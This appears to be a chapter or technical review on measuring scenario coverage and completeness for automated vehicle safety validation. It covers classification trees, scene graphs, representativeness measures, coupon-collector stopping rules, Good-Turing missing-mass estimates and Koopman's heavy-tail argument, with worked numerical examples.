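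A measure based on volume avoids intervals. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) calculates the volume by multiplying the widths of all the continuous ranges by the number of options for each discrete parameter. Coverage is the share of this volume in which the developer has verified safety. In the earlier cut-in example, the speed difference ranged from 0 to 18 m/s and the gap from 5 to 50 m. If the team examines every gap at speed differences up to 12 m/s, it has covered 67% of the volume, but the remaining third contains about 70% of the combinations in which that car crashes. A team that leaves the difficult region until last can report high coverage before it has found most of the failures.

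### Classification trees

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) measures coverage as the share of possible combinations of properties that appear in the recorded data. In its example, a car at a T-junction is about to turn left. An oncoming car is driving straight through, and a pedestrian is crossing the road that the first car is about to enter. The scenario has three yes-or-no properties: whether the car turns left or goes straight on, whether there is oncoming traffic, and whether there is a pedestrian. These make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes of scenario. The recording contains one, so coverage is 1/8, or 12.5%.

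Software checks each property with a logical formula. A car counts as driving through a junction if it is inside one for at least 80% of the moments in a recording segment. A pedestrian counts as having crossed if they are in the car's lane and no more than 10 m ahead of it at some point. Someone who crosses 11 m ahead therefore falls into the "no pedestrian" class, which could matter at higher speeds.

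The percentage means little until the team removes combinations that can't occur. For example, three other properties might be whether the road has several lanes in the car's direction, whether the car changes lanes, and whether it overtakes. These again give eight combinations, but if changing lanes and overtaking both require several lanes, only five are possible: one for a single-lane road and four for a road with several. A team that has recorded all five would score 100% against the corrected list, but only 62.5%, the highest score possible, against the original list.

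A tree corrects this by placing "changes lanes" and "overtakes" on the branch for roads with several lanes. To count the classes, the program adds the branches' counts where exactly one branch can apply and multiplies them where all of them apply. Each optional property at the end of a branch doubles the count. Here that gives 1 + (2 × 2) = 5 classes. Schallau and colleagues note that this is only an upper limit, because the tree can still contain combinations that never happen on a real road.

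A team can also remove too many combinations. Schallau and colleagues give "no overtaking without multiple lanes" as an example of such a dependency. But their definition of a single-lane road counts only the lanes in the car's own direction, and drivers on country roads overtake in the oncoming lane. If the tree excludes this, a dangerous manoeuvre disappears from the list and the score goes up. The team should record a reason for each combination it removes and check it against recordings.

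Schallau and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated runs in CARLA, each lasting five minutes. They analysed the runs from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which produced 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. Coverage depended heavily on which properties they included:

| Properties included | Classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
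| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All properties | 26% |

Scores for the same driving thus range from 26% to 100%. More driving of the same kind would raise the lower scores only slowly. For roads, signs and other road users combined, 15 classes made up about three-quarters of the segments, and another 160 made up the rest.

### Traffic scenes as graphs

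Trees become awkward when the number of road users varies, because each additional vehicle needs more properties. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) instead represents each scene as a graph, in which every road user is a point with a speed, a type and a position on the road. Lines between the points show who is ahead of whom in the same lane, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way.

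The program first finds all such relationships within set distances, for example 100 m for vehicles in the same lane. It then leaves out any line that other lines already imply, so if car A follows B and B follows C, it doesn't draw a line from A to C.

Mühlenstädt and Bause drew 18 small graphs by hand to represent common patterns, such as a cut-in or a row of vehicles at an intersection. Their program searches each scene for these patterns and ignores any other road users. They ran it on 2,050 scenes from CARLA and 17,000 from Argoverse 2, a set of recordings from six American cities. "Node coverage" was 62%, which appears to mean that 62% of the road users belonged to at least one pattern. This resembles the type II measure based on road users.

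The comparison between real and simulated traffic is more informative:

| Pattern | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

A team that relied on these simulations would test following other vehicles but almost never test a cut-out at an intersection. Mühlenstädt and Bause also found gaps within patterns, flagging any speed range that was reasonably common in the real data but less than 15% as common in the simulation. One such gap was vehicles in a neighbouring lane at 12 to 15 m/s. Their results for combinations of patterns are harder to use because they include patterns, such as merging, that are missing from the list of 18.

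They also trained a neural network to turn each graph into a list of 192 numbers, so that similar scenes have similar numbers. A team can then look for real scenes that have no close simulated counterpart, without first drawing any patterns. But the training determines what counts as similar. The network learned to treat two copies of a scene as equivalent despite small random changes to speeds and distances and the removal of about one line in ten from the graph. Its input also omits the weather, so the same traffic gets identical numbers on a dry road and on ice.

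*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) describes a newer method that adds some of what these graphs lack. The method also uses information from video and was tested on 850 driving logs of 15 seconds each. It finds every instance of a scenario and its location, so a reviewer can watch the recordings behind a coverage figure.

### How closely a set of scenarios matches real traffic

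A catalogue can contain every category of scenario but in very different proportions from real traffic. As with Waymo's testing library, this matters mainly if a team uses the failure rate across the catalogue to estimate risk.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure this mismatch by the total variation distance:

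*D* = ½ × Σ |share of the category in the test set − share in real traffic|

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two have no category in common. Nobody knows the real shares exactly, so the method combines observed counts with a prior estimate, which may come from experts or weather records. The estimated share of a category is

(*s* × prior share + number observed) / (*s* + total observed)

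The strength *s* expresses confidence in the prior as an equivalent number of observations. The analyst gives a range of values for *s* rather than a single one, which produces a range of distances.

Suppose 40% of a team's tests take place in rain. Experts estimate that rain accounts for 20% of driving, and the team gives this estimate a strength equal to 5 to 20 observed drives. If the team then observes 100 drives, ten of them in rain, the estimated real share of rain is between 10.5% and 11.7%, and the distance between the test share and the real share is between 0.28 and 0.30. If it observes only ten drives, one in rain, the distance is between 0.23 and 0.27. This range is wider because the result depends more on the experts' estimate when there are fewer observed drives.

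In the published example, weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed each have two values, which makes 32 categories. The test set has 1,600 synthetic scenarios and deliberately includes more bad weather, urban roads, night driving, heavy traffic and low speeds. The distance was between 0.0011 and 0.0045 for prior strengths from 5 to 20. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude from this that the set is highly representative.

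That conclusion is doubtful. The probabilities and weights they list put the test set about 0.11 from the prior estimate of real traffic, so the extra difficult scenarios should have produced a visible mismatch. The reported distance also grows almost in proportion to the prior's strength and would be close to zero with no prior. This would happen if the "observed" counts came from the test set. The example therefore illustrates the calculation but doesn't test it against independent field data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge more generally that both distributions often come from the same limited data, and that treating them as independent can hide shared biases.

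Even with good field data, a small distance is weak evidence that the test set covers rare dangers. If a category makes up 0.4% of driving and the test set omits it, the distance may be only 0.004. A team would need to look at the individual categories to notice the omission.

### From a gap to a revision

A coverage report helps refinement when it lists the missing situations and someone finds out why each is missing. The last example in the table is illustrative.

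| Gap | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic at a give-way sign never occurs in the CARLA runs | The three maps have only one such sign, on a small side road | Use other maps |
| Cut-outs at intersections are rare in simulation | The simulated traffic is largely random | Create these scenes deliberately |
| Only 12 lane changes with a vehicle behind also include another vehicle moving to the right | The combination is rare on the recorded roads | Search other databases for it |
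| A quarter of recorded motorway time has no scenario | No category fits | Add categories, after checking what nearby vehicles were doing |
| A recorded car overtakes on a single-lane road, which the tree excludes | The team wrongly called it impossible | Restore the combination |

The first three gaps require more data or different tests, and only the last two require changes to the catalogue. Adding a new category for every gap would lengthen the catalogue and worsen the shortages.

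The full tree of Schallau and colleagues left 3,702 classes unobserved, too many to investigate one by one. They therefore looked for pairs of properties that never occurred together and found only five. One of these pairs was overtaking and changing lanes, which is surprising after 1,104 hours of driving. Overtaking appeared in just 0.25% of the segments on roads with several lanes, so the pair may be missing because the simulated drivers rarely overtake. The formula for overtaking may also miss some cases, or the division into segments may separate the lane change from the rest of the manoeuvre. The team should rule out these errors before it collects more data.

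### What the vocabulary leaves out

Each of these measures compares a catalogue or data set with a list that a person wrote or an algorithm learned. A hazard missing from the list can't lower the score. If a team has observed all eight classes in the left-turn example, its coverage is 100%, even if it has never seen a pedestrian turn back halfway. Situation coverage for robots has the same weakness.

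Coverage measured against an established list can still miss situations that the list omits. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) labels driving scenes with 95 types of conflict from an American study of human drivers. People label a small sample, a large vision-language model learns to label more, and a smaller model then learns to predict those labels from the car's own sensor data, using less computation. This makes it practical to measure coverage over an entire fleet. But a list of the ways human drivers crash is unlikely to include a driverless car that stops in front of floodwater and blocks the only passable lane.

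In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) list 21 behaviours that a vehicle must be able to perform, such as merging, stopping at signals and docking at a depot. They argue that safety validation needs such a list as a coverage target, but they describe their own as illustrative and incomplete. The list does not include deciding whether a road is passable, so a vehicle could demonstrate all 21 behaviours and still drive onto a flooded road.

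A measure with no fixed list of possibilities has a different drawback. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues describes methods that track how many new sequences of manoeuvres appear as recording continues. Because nobody knows the total number of sequences, these methods can't produce a percentage, and it is hard to say how much data is enough. Measures on which a team can realistically reach 100% give a clear target, but the team has to decide beforehand what can happen.

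Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, reply that the team has to justify the list separately. They define coverage as a quantity but completeness as a yes-or-no property. A set of categories is sufficiently complete for a use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp use "completeness" differently, to refer to missing detail. A percentage can't establish completeness in Glasmacher and colleagues' sense, so they break the claim that a set is complete into smaller claims and try to refute each one.

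For instance, one claim is that the catalogue defines every basic interaction between the tested car and one other road user. Analysts test the counter-claim, that some interactions fit no definition, by searching recordings for such an interaction. For this search to work, the rules must not include a catch-all category such as "not a vehicle". Knowledge about the system can also settle a claim. Radar cannot detect colour, so a catalogue for a radar-only system can leave colour out.

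Glasmacher and colleagues applied this to inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories at four German intersections. The software found 59,253 basic interactions, with at least one in every second. They acknowledge that four intersections are far too few for a realistic ODD. The test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because a second counts as described if it contains one known interaction, whatever else is happening. In this example, they also assume that the system responds only to the movements of other road users, and they leave out perception, one of the main concerns of SOTIF.

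The reply still improves on a bare percentage because it lets reviewers challenge the choice of vocabulary one claim at a time and ties the result to a particular system and use. It doesn't reveal the unnamed hazard. Glasmacher and colleagues accept that identifying unforeseen scenarios requires outside information, not argument alone. They also accept that a catalogue may stop being complete when new kinds of road user or junction appear, so they recommend comparing it regularly with new data. The 2025 review adds that they never define "adequately", so the team and its assessors have to agree on a standard.

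In the inD recordings, the number of different basic interactions levelled off as the amount of data grew. This is encouraging, but rare situations can still be missing when the curve looks flat. Glasmacher and colleagues say that judging whether it is flat enough requires knowing the probability of each kind of scenario and the confidence level needed for the safety case.

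## Estimating what has not yet been seen

When new recordings stop adding categories, the catalogue may be nearly complete, or the remaining categories may be rare. Statistics can help a team judge which explanation is more likely. The team can calculate how likely it was to miss a category of a given rarity, and estimate how often the machine will encounter something that matches no recorded category.

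### Three divided by the probability

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 turns back halfway across the road. The chance that one recorded crossing doesn't show this is 0.999, and the chance that *n* independent recordings all fail to show it is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. In general, a team misses a category of probability *p* in *n* independent observations with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a 95% chance of seeing the category at least once, this has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives

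*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The team therefore needs about 3,000 recorded crossings to be 95% sure of catching a pedestrian who turns back. For 99%, the factor is 4.6 instead of 3, so it needs about 4,600.

The rule also works backwards. If nobody turns back in 3,000 crossings, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 does so. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, applies the same reasoning to crashes in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). If the target is one critical mishap per 100 million miles, he recommends testing for three to ten times that distance. Three times is enough only if the test produces no mishap.

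The 95% applies to one category at a time. If there are 100 unrecorded categories, each with a probability of one in 1,000, a team with 3,000 observations will probably have missed about five of them. Its chance of having seen all 100 is 0.6%. Raising that to 95% takes about 7,600 observations.

### Waiting for every category to turn up

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turn this into a rule for ending data collection. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers someone must buy to complete an album. The method has four steps:

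1. The team sorts its recorded scenarios into categories and calculates the share of each.
2. It adds a hypothetical undiscovered category with probability *p*<sub>new</sub> and scales down the other shares so that the total is still 1.
3. A computer draws scenarios at random until every category has appeared, including the hypothetical one, and notes how many draws this took. It repeats the experiment many times.
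4. The team finds the number *S* within which 95% of these experiments were complete. If it has recorded more than *S* real scenarios and no new category has appeared, it can stop.

Hauer and colleagues tried this on four sets of categories. They based the six-category city set on real driving data and invented the others.

| Known categories | Rarest known category | *S* for *p*<sub>new</sub> = 0.001 | *S* for 0.0001 | *S* for 0.00001 |
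|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 15 | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, 45 | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, 30 | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of these numbers are 3/*p*<sub>new</sub>, because when the hypothetical category is much rarer than the known ones, the known ones have nearly always appeared by the time it does. The two motorway figures in the last column are about 11% higher than this rule gives, and Hauer and colleagues don't explain why.

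The larger city set behaves differently because fifteen of its categories have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Drawing all fifteen takes about 46,000 attempts, and a new category with a probability of 0.001 would have appeared long before then.

In one example from Hauer and colleagues, a team has 50,000 motorway scenarios in 45 categories. To be 99% confident of having seen a further category with a probability of 0.0001, if one exists, the team needs 46,561 scenarios, so it can stop. For a probability of 0.00001, it needs 512,982, so it has to continue. Hauer and colleagues describe the first result as a 99% probability that no such category exists. This overstates the result, because the calculation gives the probability that the team would have seen the category if it existed. The probability that it exists also depends on how plausible it was before the data were collected.

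*p*<sub>new</sub> is difficult to choose, but one way is to start from the size of the planned service. If a fleet will drive past a million pedestrians a day, a category with a probability of 0.0001 will occur about 100 times a day, so it is too common to leave undiscovered.

### The same recordings in 64, 128 and 253 categories

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. Their 9,841 training scenarios each last three seconds and include up to nine vehicles. A neural network sorted them by similarity into 64, 128 or 256 categories, although it left three of the 256 empty. The table shows how many scenarios the method then required at 95% confidence:

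| Categories used | *p*<sub>new</sub> = 0.001 | *p*<sub>new</sub> = 0.0001 | *p*<sub>new</sub> = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

A rarer new category requires more data, as the 3/*p* rule predicts, although one sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round.

For a new category with a probability of 0.001, the 9,841 scenarios pass the test with 64 categories but fail it with 128, because sorting the same recordings more finely produces rarer known categories. A category that appears once in 9,841 scenarios has an estimated probability of 1/9,841, so the simulated collector needs about 29,500 draws to be 95% sure of finding it, which is nearly all of the 29,986 required with 128 categories. Two such categories would require about 36,000 draws, close to the result for 253 categories. With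 64 categories, even the rarest must have appeared about eight times, or the required number would be higher than 3,853.

More generally, a category that appears *k* times in *n* recordings requires about 3*n*/*k* recordings. A data set of any size therefore fails if it contains a category seen only once or twice. Recording more doesn't necessarily help, because the new recordings may add other categories that appear only once.

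The earlier finding that the number of categories has no effect applies only when the new category is rarer than all the known ones. The larger city set had already shown that the number can have an effect when the new category is not the rarest. Roßberg and colleagues nevertheless say their result contradicts the earlier finding.

The failure with 128 categories means that the team has only one example of at least one category, which is too few to estimate a range of speeds or distances. It is not evidence that a category is missing, because one sighting is enough to add a category to the list. If an unknown category had a probability of 0.001, a team making 9,841 independent observations would miss it about once in 19,000 attempts, however many known categories there were.

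A team could also turn a failure into a pass by merging its rare categories. Roßberg and colleagues warn that too few categories would group dissimilar scenarios together, and they know of no reliable measure for choosing the number. The team should therefore choose its categories before it runs the test, using other criteria, such as whether they require different behaviour from the car.

The probabilities in this experiment differ from those in real traffic. Roßberg and colleagues selected roughly equal numbers of scenarios in which the car keeps its lane, moves left and moves right, so lane changes make up about two-thirds of the data. If they made up 10% of real traffic, a type of lane change with a share of 0.001 in this data set would have a share of 0.00015 on the road. Finding it there would take about 20,000 observations instead of 3,000.

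They also capped the simulation at 100,000 runs because their formula required trillions, and they describe the results as approximations. The cap probably introduced little error, since the figures in the last column are all within about 1% of 3/*p*<sub>new</sub>.

### Counting the categories seen once

The shares of the categories in a data set always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for categories that nobody has recorded. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) illustrates the problem with an urn of coloured balls. After drawing some balls and putting each one back, what is the chance that the next has a colour not yet drawn? This chance is the missing mass. The usual estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

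missing mass ≈ number of categories seen exactly once / number of observations

This works because an observation removed at random can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its category is new to the remaining data only if that category appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such an observation is the fraction above.

*STADS* (2018) recounts that Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. The paper applies the estimate to automated software testing, where each new behaviour of a program is like a new species to an ecologist. The tester doesn't need to know how many species exist, which makes the estimate useful for scenarios too, because nobody knows how many categories of scenario a street contains.

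Suppose a team has recorded 2,000 pedestrians at crossings:

| What the pedestrian does | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Crosses steadily | 1,580 |
| Waits for the car to pass | 290 |
| Hurries | 97 |
| Stops halfway | 20 |
| Turns back | 5 |
| Returns for a dropped bag | 2 |
| Crosses diagonally | 2 |
| Kneels to tie a shoelace | 1 |
| Chases a dog | 1 |
| Carries a ladder | 1 |
| Walks backwards while filming | 1 |

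Four categories appear once, so the estimated missing mass is 4/2,000, or 0.2%. About one pedestrian in 500 will do something that isn't on the list.

If none of the recorded crossings ended in a collision, this figure is also an upper limit on the estimated chance that the next one will, since a collision would be new and the missing mass includes everything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies this argument to program errors. The limit is weak here, because a fleet that passes 100,000 pedestrians a day would meet about 200 who match no category.

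The estimate can be imprecise. By chance, the team might have seen two or eight of these categories once, giving a result of 0.1% or 0.4%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error in the worst case is about 0.61/*n*. For 2,000 observations, that means a typical error of 1.7 percentage points, far larger than the 0.2% estimate itself. The pedestrian data are far from the worst case because so few categories appear only once, but a team still shouldn't report the result to three decimal places. If no category appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. The 3/*p* rule then gives a safer limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, for any single missing category.

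A category with one example is only slightly better understood than one with none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the idea to every state of the world for which a machine-learning system has too little data. The estimated chance that the next pedestrian belongs to a category seen exactly once is twice the number of categories seen twice, divided by the number of observations. Here that is 2 × 2/2,000, or 0.2%. When the missing mass is added, about one pedestrian in 250 will do something the team has recorded at most once.

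### Discovery curves and when to stop recording

A discovery curve plots the number of categories found against the number of observations. Its expected slope at any point is the missing mass. A slope of 0.002 means the team is finding about one new category per 500 pedestrians. At that rate, 1,000 more pedestrians would add two categories, but the curve normally flattens as the team finds the more common ones.

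The Good-Toulmin formula takes the flattening into account. If a team increases its data by a fraction *t*, the expected number of new categories is

*t*Φ<sub>1</sub> − *t*²Φ<sub>2</sub> + *t*³Φ<sub>3</sub> − …

where Φ<sub>1</sub> is the number of categories seen once, Φ<sub>2</sub> the number seen twice, and so on. For 1,000 more pedestrians, *t* = 0.5 and the formula gives (0.5 × 4) − (0.25 × 2) plus a very small remainder, or about 1.5 new categories.

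*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the formula performs well up to *t* = 1, a doubling of the data, but can become unstable beyond that. In the pedestrian example, with *t* = 2, the category "stops halfway", seen 20 times, contributes −2<sup>20</sup>, or about minus a million categories, to the estimate, so the formula cannot be used to predict what a million pedestrians will do from a sample of 2,000.

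To decide whether to continue, the team also needs to know how fast the missing mass is falling. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), a study of uncertainty in generative models, estimates the reduction from one more observation as 2Φ<sub>2</sub>/*n*², which here is 4/4,000,000, or one in a million. Another 1,000 pedestrians would lower the missing mass from 0.2% to roughly 0.1%, and the team can compare this improvement with the cost of recording them.

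The methods give different answers for the same 2,000 pedestrians:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 3/*p* rule | A 95% chance of having seen any one category that makes up at least 0.15% of crossings |
| Coupon collector, *p*<sub>new</sub> = 0.0015 | Not enough data; the four categories seen once raise the requirement to about 8,700 |
| Good-Turing estimate | A 0.2% chance that the next pedestrian does something new |
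| Good-Toulmin formula | About 1.5 new categories from 1,000 more pedestrians |

The Good-Turing estimate is the most useful for deciding when to stop, because it measures how often the car will meet something in service that the catalogue does not cover. The team should set the acceptable missing mass before it looks at the data, and can then check the result on new recordings from other streets. If 1,500 new pedestrians all fit the catalogue, the team can be 95% confident that the missing mass on those streets is below 0.2%.

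*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, applies the same logic to road tests, drawing on decades of work on when software is ready to ship. It defines a surprise as a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the developers didn't know was there. If a car fails to do what its developers specified, that is an ordinary fault and shouldn't be counted as a surprise. This makes the count more informative than the number of safety driver takeovers, which includes both surprises and ordinary faults.

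If surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably occur about as often after deployment. If none has occurred in 100,000 hours, the 3/*p* rule puts the rate below one in about 33,000 hours with 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, could still meet one every three or four days.

A discovery curve can also flatten because people have stopped looking. The post warns that a low rate is informative only if the team investigates near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. Repeating the same tests can also flatten the curve misleadingly. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) calls this the "pesticide paradox". When a system passes a set of tests, this shows only that it is free of the bugs those tests can find. A discovery curve for simulated scenarios therefore needs new scenarios at every step.

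### Enough data within a category

A team may have identified every scenario category and still know little about the speeds and distances within each one. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a data set is large enough to describe one activity, such as braking, and leaves the search for missing categories to later work.

They took about 2,800 instances of braking from 60 hours of driving by 20 people, excluding full stops. Each has three parameters: average deceleration, total change in speed and final speed. They estimated the distribution of these values by placing a small bell-shaped bump on every observation and adding the bumps together. The error they want to know is

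*E* ∫ (true distribution − estimated distribution)² d*x*

where *E* means the average over possible data sets. Nobody knows the true distribution, so they approximate this error from the estimated one. The approximation has two parts. Wide bumps blur real detail, and narrow bumps make the result depend too much on which observations happened to be in the sample. More data allow narrower bumps, so both parts shrink.

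With a threshold of 0.003, the amount of data needed depends heavily on one assumption:

| Assumption | Estimated error after *n* observations | *n* needed for 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration is independent of the two speed parameters | 0.017 × *n*<sup>−0.26</sup> | About 800 |
| All three parameters depend on one another | 0.019 × *n*<sup>−0.18</sup> | About 28,000 |

The team has more than enough data if deceleration is independent of the other parameters, but only a tenth of what it needs if it is not. De Gelder and colleagues treat deceleration as independent because its correlation with the other parameters is fairly low. But a low correlation can hide a connection that exists only in emergencies, for instance if drivers brake hardest when they need to slow down the most. Emergencies matter most for safety, so the larger data requirement is the more cautious choice.

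They suggest a threshold of about 0.01 for studying normal driving and 0.001 for edge cases. Extending their two curves to 0.001 gives about 54,000 observations with the independence assumption and about 13 million without it. At the rate in their data, collecting 13 million observations would take about 270,000 hours of driving. Extrapolating this far is unreliable, but it shows why a team might simplify its parameters before recording more data.

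*Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues, 2023) estimates that labelling a ten-second scenario costs €90 if it was recorded by a drone, €240 by roadside sensors and €740 by a car. Generating scenarios by computer is much cheaper, but the model has to be trained on recordings, and somebody has to check that its output is realistic.

Their method first estimates how the covered part of the parameter space grows as scenarios accumulate. Each scenario covers a small ellipse around its own values, and the ellipses increasingly overlap, so growth slows towards a limit. Glasmacher and colleagues describe it with the curve

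*V*(*x*) = *a* × (1 − *e*<sup>−*bx*<sup>*c*</sup></sup>)

where *x* is the number of scenarios, *a* is the limit, and *b* and *c* determine the shape. They fitted this to 13,599 pairs of starting and final speeds from German intersections and estimated that the data had reached 81.52% of the limit. Labelling that many scenarios at their prices would cost about €1.2 million from drones or €10 million from cars.

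The next step is to find the cheapest point at which to stop recording scenarios and start generating them. If the team records too few, the model makes more errors, checking costs more, and the required coverage may be unreachable. Recording too many wastes money on scenarios that the team could have generated. Costs rise steeply as the coverage target approaches 100%. Glasmacher and colleagues conclude that generated scenarios can replace some of the recordings but not all of them.

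This is a sensible way to decide how much data to collect for a scenario that the team has already defined. The team can't use it to determine how much data it needs to find unknown scenarios, which Glasmacher and colleagues list among the things they did not quantify. The curve's limit also depends on the recordings, so if they contain only daytime driving, the curve levels off at the limit for daytime.

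### When the assumptions fail

All the methods for counting categories rely on independent observations, but driving data come in clusters. Suppose a team records 3,000 pedestrians on 100 trips, 30 on each. If people behave differently in snow, the relevant sample size is 100, because all 30 pedestrians on a trip share the same weather. By the 3/*p* rule, the team can be confident only of having seen conditions that occur on at least 3% of its trips. Location has a similar effect. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains.

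One remedy is to count trips, days or storms instead of individual pedestrians. Another is to divide the data by situation, as Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) do in *CUBICS* for machine-learning components such as pedestrian detectors. They argue that a single failure rate for all conditions is rarely adequate when performance depends strongly on context. If a detector makes no errors in 10,000 encounters, its error rate is probably below 0.03%. But if only 200 of those encounters were in heavy rain, the corresponding upper limit for heavy rain is 1.5%.

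Herd and colleagues give each situation its own estimate and an explicit measure of uncertainty,

*u* = *W* / (number of observations + *W*)

where *W* is usually the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, safe and unsafe, eight observations at night in the rain leave an uncertainty of 20%, and 1,998 observations on clear days leave 0.1%. The estimates for each situation then combine according to how often the situation occurs. The method still assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation, so a team that has one entry for "rain" may need to separate drizzle from a cloudburst.

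These estimates also assume that the world stays the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update and every change in the operating environment could invalidate earlier experience. A new catalogue category usually remains valid after a software update, since pedestrians still turn back, but evidence that the car copes with it may no longer apply. If a city legalised electric scooters last spring, only recordings made since then can show how people ride them there. If 10,000 of a team's 100,000 observations date from after the change, the team should use 10,000 as the sample size in its calculations for scooters.

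Correct sorting matters just as much, because a team can only count a new category if somebody notices it. If analysts recognise a new kind of event with probability *d*, the required number of observations rises from 3/*p* to 3/(*pd*). At *d* = 0.2, they need five times as much data. A program without a "none of these" option has *d* = 0, so no amount of data is enough. The neural network that sorted the motorway scenarios has this problem, because its number of categories was fixed in advance.

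Errors can also create categories that don't exist. If two of the four rare pedestrians were tracking faults, the missing mass in the example falls from 0.2% to 0.1%. Glasmacher and colleagues saw a similar effect in an internal data set of about 1.6 million trajectories, where rare errors kept extending the covered area, so the curve never levelled off. They suggest treating this as a warning that the data contain faults. Reviewing every category that appears only once takes little work and greatly affects the result.

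Finally, the missing mass measures how often something new will happen, not how much harm it will do. Suppose 0.1% of encounters are new and one in 1,000 of these ends in a collision, which gives one collision per million encounters. If only 0.001% are new but half of these end in a collision, there are five per million. A team that reports only the missing mass would rate the second case 100 times better, even though it has five times as many collisions. The team therefore needs a separate estimate of how the car performs in unfamiliar situations.

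### Many rare surprises

Koopman's heavy-tail argument concerns what happens when rare events are extremely numerous. The slides from 2018 compare two imaginary worlds, in each of which a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles of testing | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
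| Miles per surprise after developers fix every kind they saw | Far more than a million, with luck | 1.01 million |

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, testing and fixing can remove almost all the risk. If there are 100,000, the developers find and fix about 1,000 of them, which makes the car only 1% better. Halving the rate of surprises in that case would take about 69 billion miles of driving, more than 250 times the driverless mileage that Waymo's safety analysis covered by June 2026.

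Each of the 100,000 rare events is negligible on its own, but together they produce as many surprises as the 100 common ones. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies this to the iterative process in the SOTIF standard. Finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might cost too much, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe.

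Only data can show whether real roads have a tail this heavy, and Koopman's slide on the real world puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". The Good-Turing estimate offers a way to check. If a team logs surprises for a billion miles without fixing anything, it will record about 1,000, whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000. With 100 kinds, nearly every kind will appear several times, whereas with 100,000, about 99% of the surprises will be the only one of their kind. A company would therefore reveal more about the tail by publishing how many of its surprises were repeats than by publishing only the total.

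The comparison also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Some fixes should remove more, since software that learns to recognise people in yellow raincoats may also get better at recognising people in yellow overalls. If each fix removed 50 kinds instead of one, the billion miles would cut the rate by about 40% instead of 1%. But a fix can also fail. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

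A car doesn't have to know every surprise in advance if it can recognise that something is unfamiliar and respond safely. Koopman writes that the safety question "was never about catching them all" but about the risk that remains. Suppose surprises occur once per million miles and the car handles 99% of them safely, by slowing down, stopping somewhere harmless or asking a remote assistant. It then mishandles one per 100 million miles, a hundredfold improvement that doesn't depend on listing the surprises.

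A team can test this ability with far less driving than it would need to find every surprise. If the car handles about 300 unfamiliar situations without a failure, the 3/*p* rule gives 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than 1% of such situations. In the heavy-tailed world, a billion miles would provide about 1,000 of them. The team must judge the car on its first encounter with each one, before any retraining, because afterwards the situation is no longer unfamiliar.

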